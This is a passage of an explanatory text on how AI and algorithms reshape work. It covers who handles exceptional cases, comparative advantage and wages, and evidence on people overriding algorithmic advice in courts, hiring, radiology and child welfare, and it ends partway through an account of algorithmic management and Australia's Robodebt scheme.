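### Who handles the exceptions?

An office where AI can decide 90% of claims may still need far more than a tenth of its clerks. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) explains that a success rate on routine cases doesn't measure how much work the other cases take. If 9,000 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims took twelve minutes each, the other 1,000 must have averaged about an hour and a half, because the overall average was twenty minutes. Automating the 9,000 would then remove only 54% of the work. The office would still need about ten of its 22 clerks, and all ten would spend their time on difficult cases.

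Firms have long organised themselves around such cases. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." The economist Luis Garicano published a model of this arrangement in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extended it to AI. In the 2023 version, a person's knowledge z is the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass on what they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes the solver a fraction h of the time a whole job takes, whether or not she knows the answer. One solver can therefore support 1/(h × (1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. If h is one half and workers can solve 80% of problems, a solver can support ten of them. If they can solve 90%, she can support twenty.

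Ide and Talamàs then let firms rent computing power to run AI agents that all have the same knowledge. People's work then depends on how much the agents know. If the agents know about as much as the people who did routine work, firms use them for that work and more people move into solving exceptions. If the agents know as much as the former solvers, the least knowledgeable workers turn to AI for help, and the weakest human solvers go back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, because cheap agents let them apply their expertise to more problems. Anyone whose knowledge equals the AI's loses, because a firm can rent an equivalent agent.

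The result changes if AI can only advise, for technical or legal reasons. It then cannot compete with people for routine work but can still help them with hard problems, so the least knowledgeable people benefit most. But total output is lower because some computing power stands idle. In this model, a government that bans AI from acting alone would make pay more equal but reduce total output.

People stay employed in Ide and Talamàs's model partly because it assumes there is more work than people and machines together can do. When they drop that assumption, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, and only people who can solve problems it can't still have jobs. The model also assumes that the AI can't solve every problem. If it could, even the most knowledgeable people would be worse off.

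The third assumption is that all knowledge lies on a single scale, so that whoever can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. *The Turing Valley* (2024) replaces the single scale with two kinds of knowledge, and a problem may require enough of both. People and AI can then together solve problems that neither could solve alone. In the benefits office, the AI might know the regulations far better than the clerk, while only the clerk knows that the local cannery lays people off every August. It pays to keep her even if the AI knows more overall. But her advantage lasts only while her knowledge stays out of the files, and she adds some of it each time she explains a case to the software.

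### When AI is better at everything

People might keep some work even if AI could do all of it better, because of comparative advantage, the principle in trade theory that each party should do the work for which it gives up least. Suppose that with an hour of computing, AI can decide 100 claims or draft ten legal opinions, while a person can decide five claims or draft a tenth of an opinion in an hour. AI is better at both, but it gives up one opinion for every ten claims it decides, while a person gives up one for every fifty. If computing is scarce and opinions are valuable, AI should draft opinions and people should decide claims.

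Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that the economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that most people may still have well-paid jobs. The argument depends on the total amount of AI being limited. But Smith notes that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. People and AI would then compete for the same resources, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that people can afford those resources.

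Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much the work pays. In the example above, an hour of a person's work saves a twentieth of an hour of computing. If computing costs £200 an hour, no employer will pay her more than £10 an hour. If the price of computing falls to £20, she can still find work in theory, but she can earn at most £1 an hour, which is too little to live on.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar limit for a whole economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach what the computing needed to reproduce a person's work could earn in its best other use. Mohseni attributes the same conclusion to a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of national income also falls towards zero, but this can happen without a pay cut. If total income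 grew a hundredfold while wages stayed the same, workers' share would drop from 60% to 0.6%. Whether pay also falls depends on the cost of computing.

Restrepo also distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune (2026), he raises the possibility that much of today's work "may never be automated" because computing has more important uses. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring argument, people are valuable because they still do essential tasks, whereas in Restrepo's long run, AI does all the essential work and people keep the jobs that are not worth automating. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes a period when AI still cannot do some essential tasks and the second describes what follows.

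Comparative advantage works across an economy, so it gives no particular firm a reason to keep its staff. An employee also needs a desk, a manager and somebody to correct her mistakes. If these cost more than the computing she saves, a firm would not take her on even for free. In an O-ring process, where the value of each step depends on how well the others are done, a person who does lower-quality work also reduces the value of everyone else's. Comparative advantage is therefore more likely to keep people employed in work that is separate from what the machines do than in a tightly connected process.

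### A firm with no staff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the greatest advantages of AI would appear in whole firms, so it is a mistake to compare one AI with one employee. Like Genewein and colleagues, he pointed to how easily such a firm could copy its agents and how fully the copies could share what they know. The firm could also merge what the copies had learned separately.

A fully automated firm would also avoid both problems described above, because it would have no weak human link and nothing inside it would wait for a person. If AI can do every task at least as well as people, and computing is cheap, it is hard to argue against full automation on grounds of cost.

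Copying an AI agent is less useful if all the copies know the same things. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, no firm uses AI for both routine work and exceptions, because an agent that is stuck gains nothing by asking an identical copy. Each automated firm in the model consists of one agent working alone and earns only enough to cover its computing costs. Firms that combine AI agents with human experts survive alongside these automated firms. An automated firm could get around the problem by using a weaker model for routine work and a stronger one for exceptions. Ide and Talamàs find that models of different quality can coexist when the weaker one needs much less computing.

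Identical copies also make poor checkers because they share blind spots. If a process goes wrong 10% of the time and an independent checker catches 90% of the faults, errors remain in 1% of cases. If the checker is a copy that misses whatever the original missed, errors remain in 10%.

Even with perfect internal communication, agents must use computing power to read one another's records, and sharing every fact does not settle what an ambiguous fact means. Outside the firm, customers take days to reply and planning authorities take months. These delays limit the firm's speed just as the ten human hours did, and the firm can't remove them by dismissing its own staff. A firm gains least from full automation when it spends most of its time waiting for people outside it.

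Gonzalez (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind guide to research on AI and organisations, also warns that a company that keeps people entirely out of a process may be unable to recover from a breakdown because nobody is left who knows how to repair it. Keeping a few experts for that purpose pays if breakdowns are costly enough. Gonzalez wrote that no agent available in early 2026 could, on a single instruction, reorganise a company's supply of raw materials to cut its carbon footprint by a quarter without raising costs. But he expected much more capable agents soon, so a firm would be unwise to plan its staffing around that limit.

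### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess is an early case of people working with machines that eventually surpassed them. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams that combined people and computers. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any such team, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines. The result suggests that, at the time, skill at using a chess program could matter more than skill at chess. It is weaker evidence for the claim it is often cited to prove, that a person with a computer beats a computer alone.

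The programs kept improving, and Gonzalez lists Stockfish and AlphaZero among systems that outperform every human. A player who overrules a program that strong will usually make the move worse, so people have much less to contribute. How much less is uncertain, because few recent tournaments have tested teams of people and programs against programs alone. People can still learn from a program that doesn't need their help. Gonzalez describes a 2024 experiment in which four current or former world champions studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, and all four improved.

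In Garicano's terms, chess comes close to having a single scale of knowledge. Once a program is above everyone on that scale, it has no exceptions to pass up to a person. Chess also has fixed rules, a board that shows every relevant fact and an undisputed result, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Some work in organisations is fairly similar. A delivery company planning routes, for example, has a clear target and good records, and it learns within a day whether a plan worked. The contribution of its human planners will probably shrink, as that of human players did in chess.

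A benefits office is much less like chess. Facts are missing from the file, parliament changes the rules, and people disagree about what a good decision would be. So the history of chess is weak evidence that the office could soon do without its clerks. But these differences don't show that the office will keep them, since AI could become good at finding missing facts, and a manager may settle for a target that is easy to measure.

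Professional chess still has human players. Programs now judge positions better than they do, but audiences want to watch people compete, and a stronger program can't meet that demand. Organisations that sell human company or human competition have a similar reason to keep people, for as long as their customers will pay the extra cost.

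## Do people decide better with a machine's advice?

A machine's advice usually improves people's decisions, but the machine alone would often have done even better. Researchers have tested such advice in laboratories, courts, hospitals and personnel departments. A clerk who rejects the benefits software's recommendation may make the decision worse, as chess players usually do when they overrule a stronger program, but she may also know something about the claimant that isn't in the file.

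### Two ways to score a pair

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, with AI, and how well the AI performed alone. This gave 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

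People working with a machine did considerably better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, was better alone, with an average g of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The first comparison matters to an office that must by law keep a person in charge of each decision, and the second to an office that is free to choose. The second comparison is slightly harsh, because a manager often doesn't know in advance which will be better, and choosing the better one after seeing the results may reward luck.

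The average combines very different results for two kinds of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the machine and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. A benefits clerk does both kinds of work when she decides a claim and then writes a letter explaining the decision.

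The result also depended on who was better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at two different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's score. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference on average.

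### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the benefits software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A clerk then reviews them all. She corrects 60 of the 100 errors but also reverses 90 of the correct decisions, so the office ends up with 870 right decisions and its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Accuracy falls even though she corrects 60% of the errors and reverses only 10% of the correct decisions, because there were nine times as many correct decisions as errors.

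For yes-or-no decisions, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *r* the share of its correct answers that she reverses. Letting her overrule the machine raises accuracy when c × (1 − a) is greater than r × a, or equivalently when c/r is greater than a/(1 − a). With software that is 90% accurate, the clerk has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but she is only six times as likely. The table shows how the same clerk would affect software of different quality.

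| Right answers per 1,000, software alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she reverses | Right answers after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 240 | 60 | 780 |
| 800 | 120 | 80 | 840 |
| 900 | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| 990 | 6 | 99 | 897 |

A clerk who greatly improves the decisions of poor software can therefore make those of good software worse, even if she is as skilled as before. This assumes she reviews both in the same way. In practice she might overrule the better software less often, which would reduce the harm.

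The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they may not be. Suppose the 60 errors she corrects are wrongful refusals and the 90 she introduces are overpayments. If the office considers a wrongful refusal more than 1.5 times as bad as an overpayment, her review does more good than harm even though it lowers accuracy.

When all mistakes are equally serious, it is worth overriding the machine if it is more likely than not to be wrong about that particular case. A clerk who has only the information the software used will find it hard to be that sure it is wrong when it is right nine times in ten. She can identify the exceptions if she has private information, meaning information the software lacks. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims come from people who worked at the local cannery, and the software gets only 20 of these right because nobody has recorded the August layoffs. A clerk who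 knows about the layoffs might get 45 right. If she overrules the software only on those claims, the office's total of correct decisions rises from 900 to 925.

She can easily lose this gain on the other 950 claims, of which the software gets 880 right. If she also reverses 40 of those 950 answers on a hunch that is no better than chance, she will spoil about 37 correct answers and fix about three errors. The total then falls to 891, which is worse than if she had never looked. So a person who knows something useful about some claims also has to leave the machine's answer alone on the rest.

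### Judges and managers who overrule the machine

Bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

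The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a cautious judge who releases few defendants will see few missed court dates or new arrests even if she predicts them badly. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it from the behaviour of similar defendants whose judges released almost everyone up to a given risk score. This estimate relied on the court's nearly random assignment of judges to cases.

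On these estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse if they had picked their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, so their advantage seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less skilled put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest was very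 weak evidence about the defendants who came next.

A court that wanted to let only skilled judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. The skilled judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. Even with almost 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show reliably who was skilled. A small benefits office would find it even harder to tell which of its 22 clerks to trust with overrides.

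Employers face a similar problem when they give managers a test score for each job applicant. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare staff hired with and without it. Staff hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays were valuable because new staff spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within about three months.

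Hoffman and colleagues then asked why managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. In their model, a manager values an applicant at (1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*, where *a* is the applicant's worth to the firm and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The manager's bias, *k*, runs from 0 to 1. Managers make more exceptions if they have better private information about applicants' worth to the firm or if they are more biased. If bias played no part, managers who made more exceptions should end up with better staff.

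In data on 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began, managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time, even after the researchers accounted for location and the quality of the applicants. The researchers also found no evidence that these managers' hires got more done per hour, although only some of the firms supplied data on this.

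This wasn't an experiment, and the researchers could see who was hired but not who had turned down an offer, so a manager might have taken a yellow applicant only after every green one refused. The pattern remained when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. The result may not apply to complex jobs, where an interview can reveal more, or to managers who later supervise the people they hire.

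Like the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the hiring study suggests that advice helped people, but that they lost part of the benefit. The firms did better with the test than without it, even though managers could ignore it, and they might have done better still if managers had overruled it less often.

### Disagreement about the goal

Some overrides that look like mistakes happen because the person cares about something other than what the machine predicts. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia courts, which began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of jail and prison.

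The scores influenced judges. Defendants just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those with a lenient recommendation avoided jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and in the published version of their study (2024) they reported no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

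Part of the reason was how judges treated young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Once judges had the scores, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

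Stevenson and Doleac argue that forecasts of what an algorithm could achieve may exaggerate judges' errors by counting deliberate leniency as bad prediction. They cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which an algorithm decided who stayed in jail before trial and cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population. Their objection is weaker for the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

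Judges also used their discretion in ways that are much harder to defend than mercy for the young. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, the gap between sentences for black and white defendants grew. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

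The benefits office has to settle the same question before it can judge its clerks' overrides. If the software is designed to minimize overpayments and a clerk approves doubtful claims from families with small children, her decisions will look inaccurate. If managers then remove her discretion, they will change the office's policy as well as its error rate.

### What the person knows and the machine doesn't

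In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that did outperform most radiologists on chest X-rays. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists and varied whether each one saw an X-ray alone or with the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. They scored answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

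The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing patients' clinical histories did, reducing the radiologists' average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. The AI lacked this useful information, partly because privacy law and practical obstacles make clinical histories hard to collect for training. An ideal decision maker who combined the radiologists' judgement with the AI's would have outperformed the AI and 86% of the radiologists.

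When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them. Agarwal and colleagues trace the lost benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking disease is as likely as not, then sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%. The AI also says 60%. If the two opinions were independent, the combined chance would be about 69%. If both reflect only the same shadow, the chance is still 60%, so a radiologist who raises her estimate has counted the shadow twice.

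Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have made anyone worse off, but the double counting could. The AI's estimates helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero and did harm when they put it in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed the decisions of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the average barely changed.

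Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made better use of what they knew. When someone calls to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and examined 11,802 cases to see whether screeners had noticed the errors.

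They had, to a considerable extent. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher but only about 30% of the rest. The results supported their choices, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as requiring investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They may have hesitated to dismiss these cases because they needed a supervisor's approval, and because an unnecessary investigation seemed a smaller error than failing to investigate a case that needed it.

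The screeners had several advantages over the bail judges. They had heard the call and could open the county's own records, where the data that the tool had misread were still correct. They had also learned to screen cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, since they might never acquire the skill. The study looked back at real decisions, so it cannot separate the effects of these advantages. But an office can choose to provide several of them, such as access to the original records, without which a clerk has little chance of noticing that the software's summary is wrong.

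### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a pilot relies on cockpit warnings and stops checking the instruments. In a commission error, the person acts on a false alarm, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient doesn't need.

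The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is unwarranted distrust of a machine's advice, often after someone has seen it make a mistake. People may then prefer their own judgement even when they have clear evidence that the machine is more accurate. Automation bias leads people to correct fewer of the machine's errors, while algorithm aversion leads them to override more of its correct answers.

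De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier studies of what produces automation bias and aversion to a machine's advice. Complex tasks and time pressure encourage automation bias, and people are less prone to it when they know they will have to answer for a decision. Aversion grows when people repeatedly see the machine make the same mistake, can't see how it works or have no say over the result. Giving people some control over the output reduces aversion, even if they use that control to make the output less accurate.

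The kind of task may matter too. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, such as a failed engine. Most studies of aversion involve forecasts, such as predicting which students will do well. Even the best forecasting method is often wrong, so users see many failures. The division isn't strict, since the radiologists were diagnosing and still gave the AI too little weight.

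Judges may also follow a machine's advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't responding to better information. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake when they had followed a recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

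Public scrutiny can make officials follow a machine's advice more often without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Accountability may reduce automation bias in an experiment, but elected judges answer to voters, who notice a crime by a released defendant far more than the needless detention of a harmless one. A benefits office would create a similar imbalance if it disciplined clerks for overpayments but never for wrongful refusals.

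### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Almost all of this evidence comes from older tools, so these numbers don't measure how well a doctor or clerk would do with a current model. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled ended in mid-2023. The bail scores added up points for factors such as age and past arrests. Agarwal and colleagues published the latest version of their paper in August 2026, but the X-ray system they tested dates from 2019.

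The reasoning behind them still gives some idea of what to expect. As a machine gets more accurate, a person has to be more selective about overruling it. To improve on the results of software that is 99% accurate, someone must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. People may also have less information that the machine lacks. If a hospital lets an AI system read the clinical history along with the X-ray, radiologists lose part of the advantage they had in the experiment. But besides classifying cases, today's models write text, and pairs of people and machines looked most promising on creation tasks.

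An organisation can give some cases to the machine and others to people, instead of having a person review every answer the machine gives. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for their radiologists, most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its estimate. Few went to a radiologist with AI advice, though many more would have if the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgement. Training might therefore make advice useful in more cases, but simply telling people about the AI may not be enough, since these radiologists had already studied fifty examples of its output and passed a comprehension test.

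There is little direct evidence on dividing the work. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis assigned people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but could easily have been due to chance.

Suppose the benefits office's software reports high confidence on 800 of the 1,000 claims and gets 768 of them right, but gets only 132 of the other 200 right. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If clerks decide those 200 claims without seeing the software's answers and get 170 right, the office makes 938 correct decisions, compared with 870 when the clerk reviewed every claim. The gain depends on the software reporting low confidence on the claims it is likely to get wrong. If it reported high confidence in wrong answers on the cannery workers' claims, the errors would stand, because those claims would never reach a clerk who knew about the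 layoffs.

This arrangement keeps people where they add most, but it also replaces them in the 800 confident decisions, 32 of which are wrong.

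## What happened when software began to manage workers and decide public cases?

A judge or radiologist who gets advice from a machine still makes the decision. In many warehouses, delivery firms and public offices, software instead tells people what to do next, or decides their case before an official has read it. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. Governments have automated decisions about citizens for decades. Two such schemes, in Australia and the Netherlands, did so much harm that official inquiries reconstructed how they worked and who had known about the faults.

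### How a platform directs its workers

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research on algorithms in workplaces and found that employers use them for three of a manager's traditional jobs. The algorithms direct workers by restricting or recommending what they do, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

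In the studies reviewed, Uber managed drivers through a phone app. The app offered rides without showing the destination, so drivers had to accept before they could tell whether a trip would pay. It often assigned the next ride before the current one ended. The phone recorded how sharply drivers braked, passengers rated them, and the system counted the offers they refused. Drivers whose average rating or acceptance rate fell too low could lose access to the app immediately.

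In one large warehouse, handheld scanners recorded when workers were late or searched a bin that didn't hold the right item, and a program turned these records into a score. If a score stayed below target, it triggered an alert, and a manager then spoke to the worker. A manager was still involved, but the software determined whom she spoke to and what counted as poor work. If a worker's score had dropped because he stopped to help a colleague, she would learn that only by asking.

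Assembly lines and rule books also controlled workers closely. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can track more kinds of behaviour, respond at once and be harder to understand. They can also remove the manager a worker might have appealed to. A supervisor can excuse a parent who is late because of a sick child, but a driver whose account closes automatically may have nobody to explain himself to.

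Some of these systems help. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteers, used an algorithm to decide which messages to answer first. The charity had found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Volunteers' response time for the people at highest risk fell from 120 seconds to 39.

Employers can also choose how to run similar work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers competed for each task and had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory offered similar work but controlled how many tasks each person took on, so its workers could choose their hours more freely.

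Workers have found ways to resist, which Kellogg and colleagues call "algoactivism". Uber drivers logged off to avoid long trips. Mechanical Turk let only clients give ratings, so activists built Turkopticon, a separate site where workers could rate clients. At a telecommunications company, salespeople only pretended to follow recommendations they couldn't understand, and the company eventually fired many of them. UPS delivery drivers did better through their union, which won an agreement that the company could not discipline anyone based on tracking data alone.

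Most of this evidence comes from case studies, which show how the systems work but seldom compare them with human bosses. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the research on bias, where it is often unclear whether the algorithm treats people worse than the process it replaced.

### How common is algorithmic management?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. According to its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

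The survey's definition includes software that only allocates shifts or records working time, even if it doesn't use AI, so these figures don't mean that most employees work as Uber drivers do. Tools that affect workers more seriously are less common. Across all six countries, 14% of managers said their firms had software for penalising poor performance, and 23% said they had software for rewarding good performance. The United States was the exception, with about 90% of firms using some kind of evaluation tool, compared with 35% in the four European countries.

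About 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions. That is weak evidence, since the hiring managers who overruled a job test presumably also thought they were deciding well. The managers' worries may be more informative, because they concern tools they use themselves. Nearly two-thirds of users reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Users also said that they could not follow the software's logic (27%) and that it did not adequately protect workers' health (27%).

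Almost 90% of managers surveyed said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers. The survey did not test whether these safeguards worked.

### A right to a human decision

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024. As Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* explains, the directive requires a person to make or review decisions that greatly affect working conditions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Reviewers must have the training and authority to overrule the software.

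A platform might still try to comply by having one employee confirm 180 account closures an hour, which leaves 20 seconds for each. The directive requires enough staff for effective oversight but doesn't specify how long a review should take, so whether 20 seconds is enough will depend largely on national laws and the courts that interpret them.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many look likely to be late. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, reported in August that progress across the EU had been slow. The Czech government had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), Germany's government was still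 drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platforms. An ordinary German warehouse employee would therefore gain no right to human review from this law, even if a scanner scored her work all day.

### When the designers make the policy

In public administration, software took over gradually. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in the Dutch student grant system. At first, officials judged each student individually. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw one student arrive by car decided that he could pay for his own education. This was a street-level bureaucracy, in which the officials who deal with citizens have wide discretion.

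Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Printing decisions by computer required standard categories, which in turn required standard facts, so each automated step pushed the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. They kept their formal authority but had lost most of their real authority. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer made the decisions.

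Once students could enter their own data, the office no longer needed the typists either. It was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, where software handles every routine case and an official reviews a case only if the citizen objects. The designers and lawyers who turn legislation into code now have the discretion, and they make policy because they have to define every vague term. For example, the designers of the student system wrote the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule can affect every case the system handles, rather than just the cases of a single clerk.

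Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in automating decisions. Software decides a case without seeing who arrived by car, and they cite research that found much better legal quality where an expert system fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily, an early example of automation bias. They therefore suggested that the screen-level office might be worse than both the street-level and the system-level office.

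Bovens and Zouridis worried mainly that full automation would be too rigid. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. After cameras and computers took over in 1990, the law no longer allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses for unusual cases, public access to the rules in the software, and checks by parliament on how designers had translated its laws. They limited their argument to large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed rules, and left open whether work such as teaching or policing would change in the same way.

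### Robodebt

Australia calculates many welfare payments by the fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, but the tax office has annual figures. Under the Robodebt scheme, software spread a recipient's annual earnings evenly over the year and compared the result with what she had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the system inferred that she had been overpaid.

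Income averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of a year and then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She claims benefit only while unemployed. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| | While unemployed | While employed |
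|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | None claimed |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives her a debt of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850.

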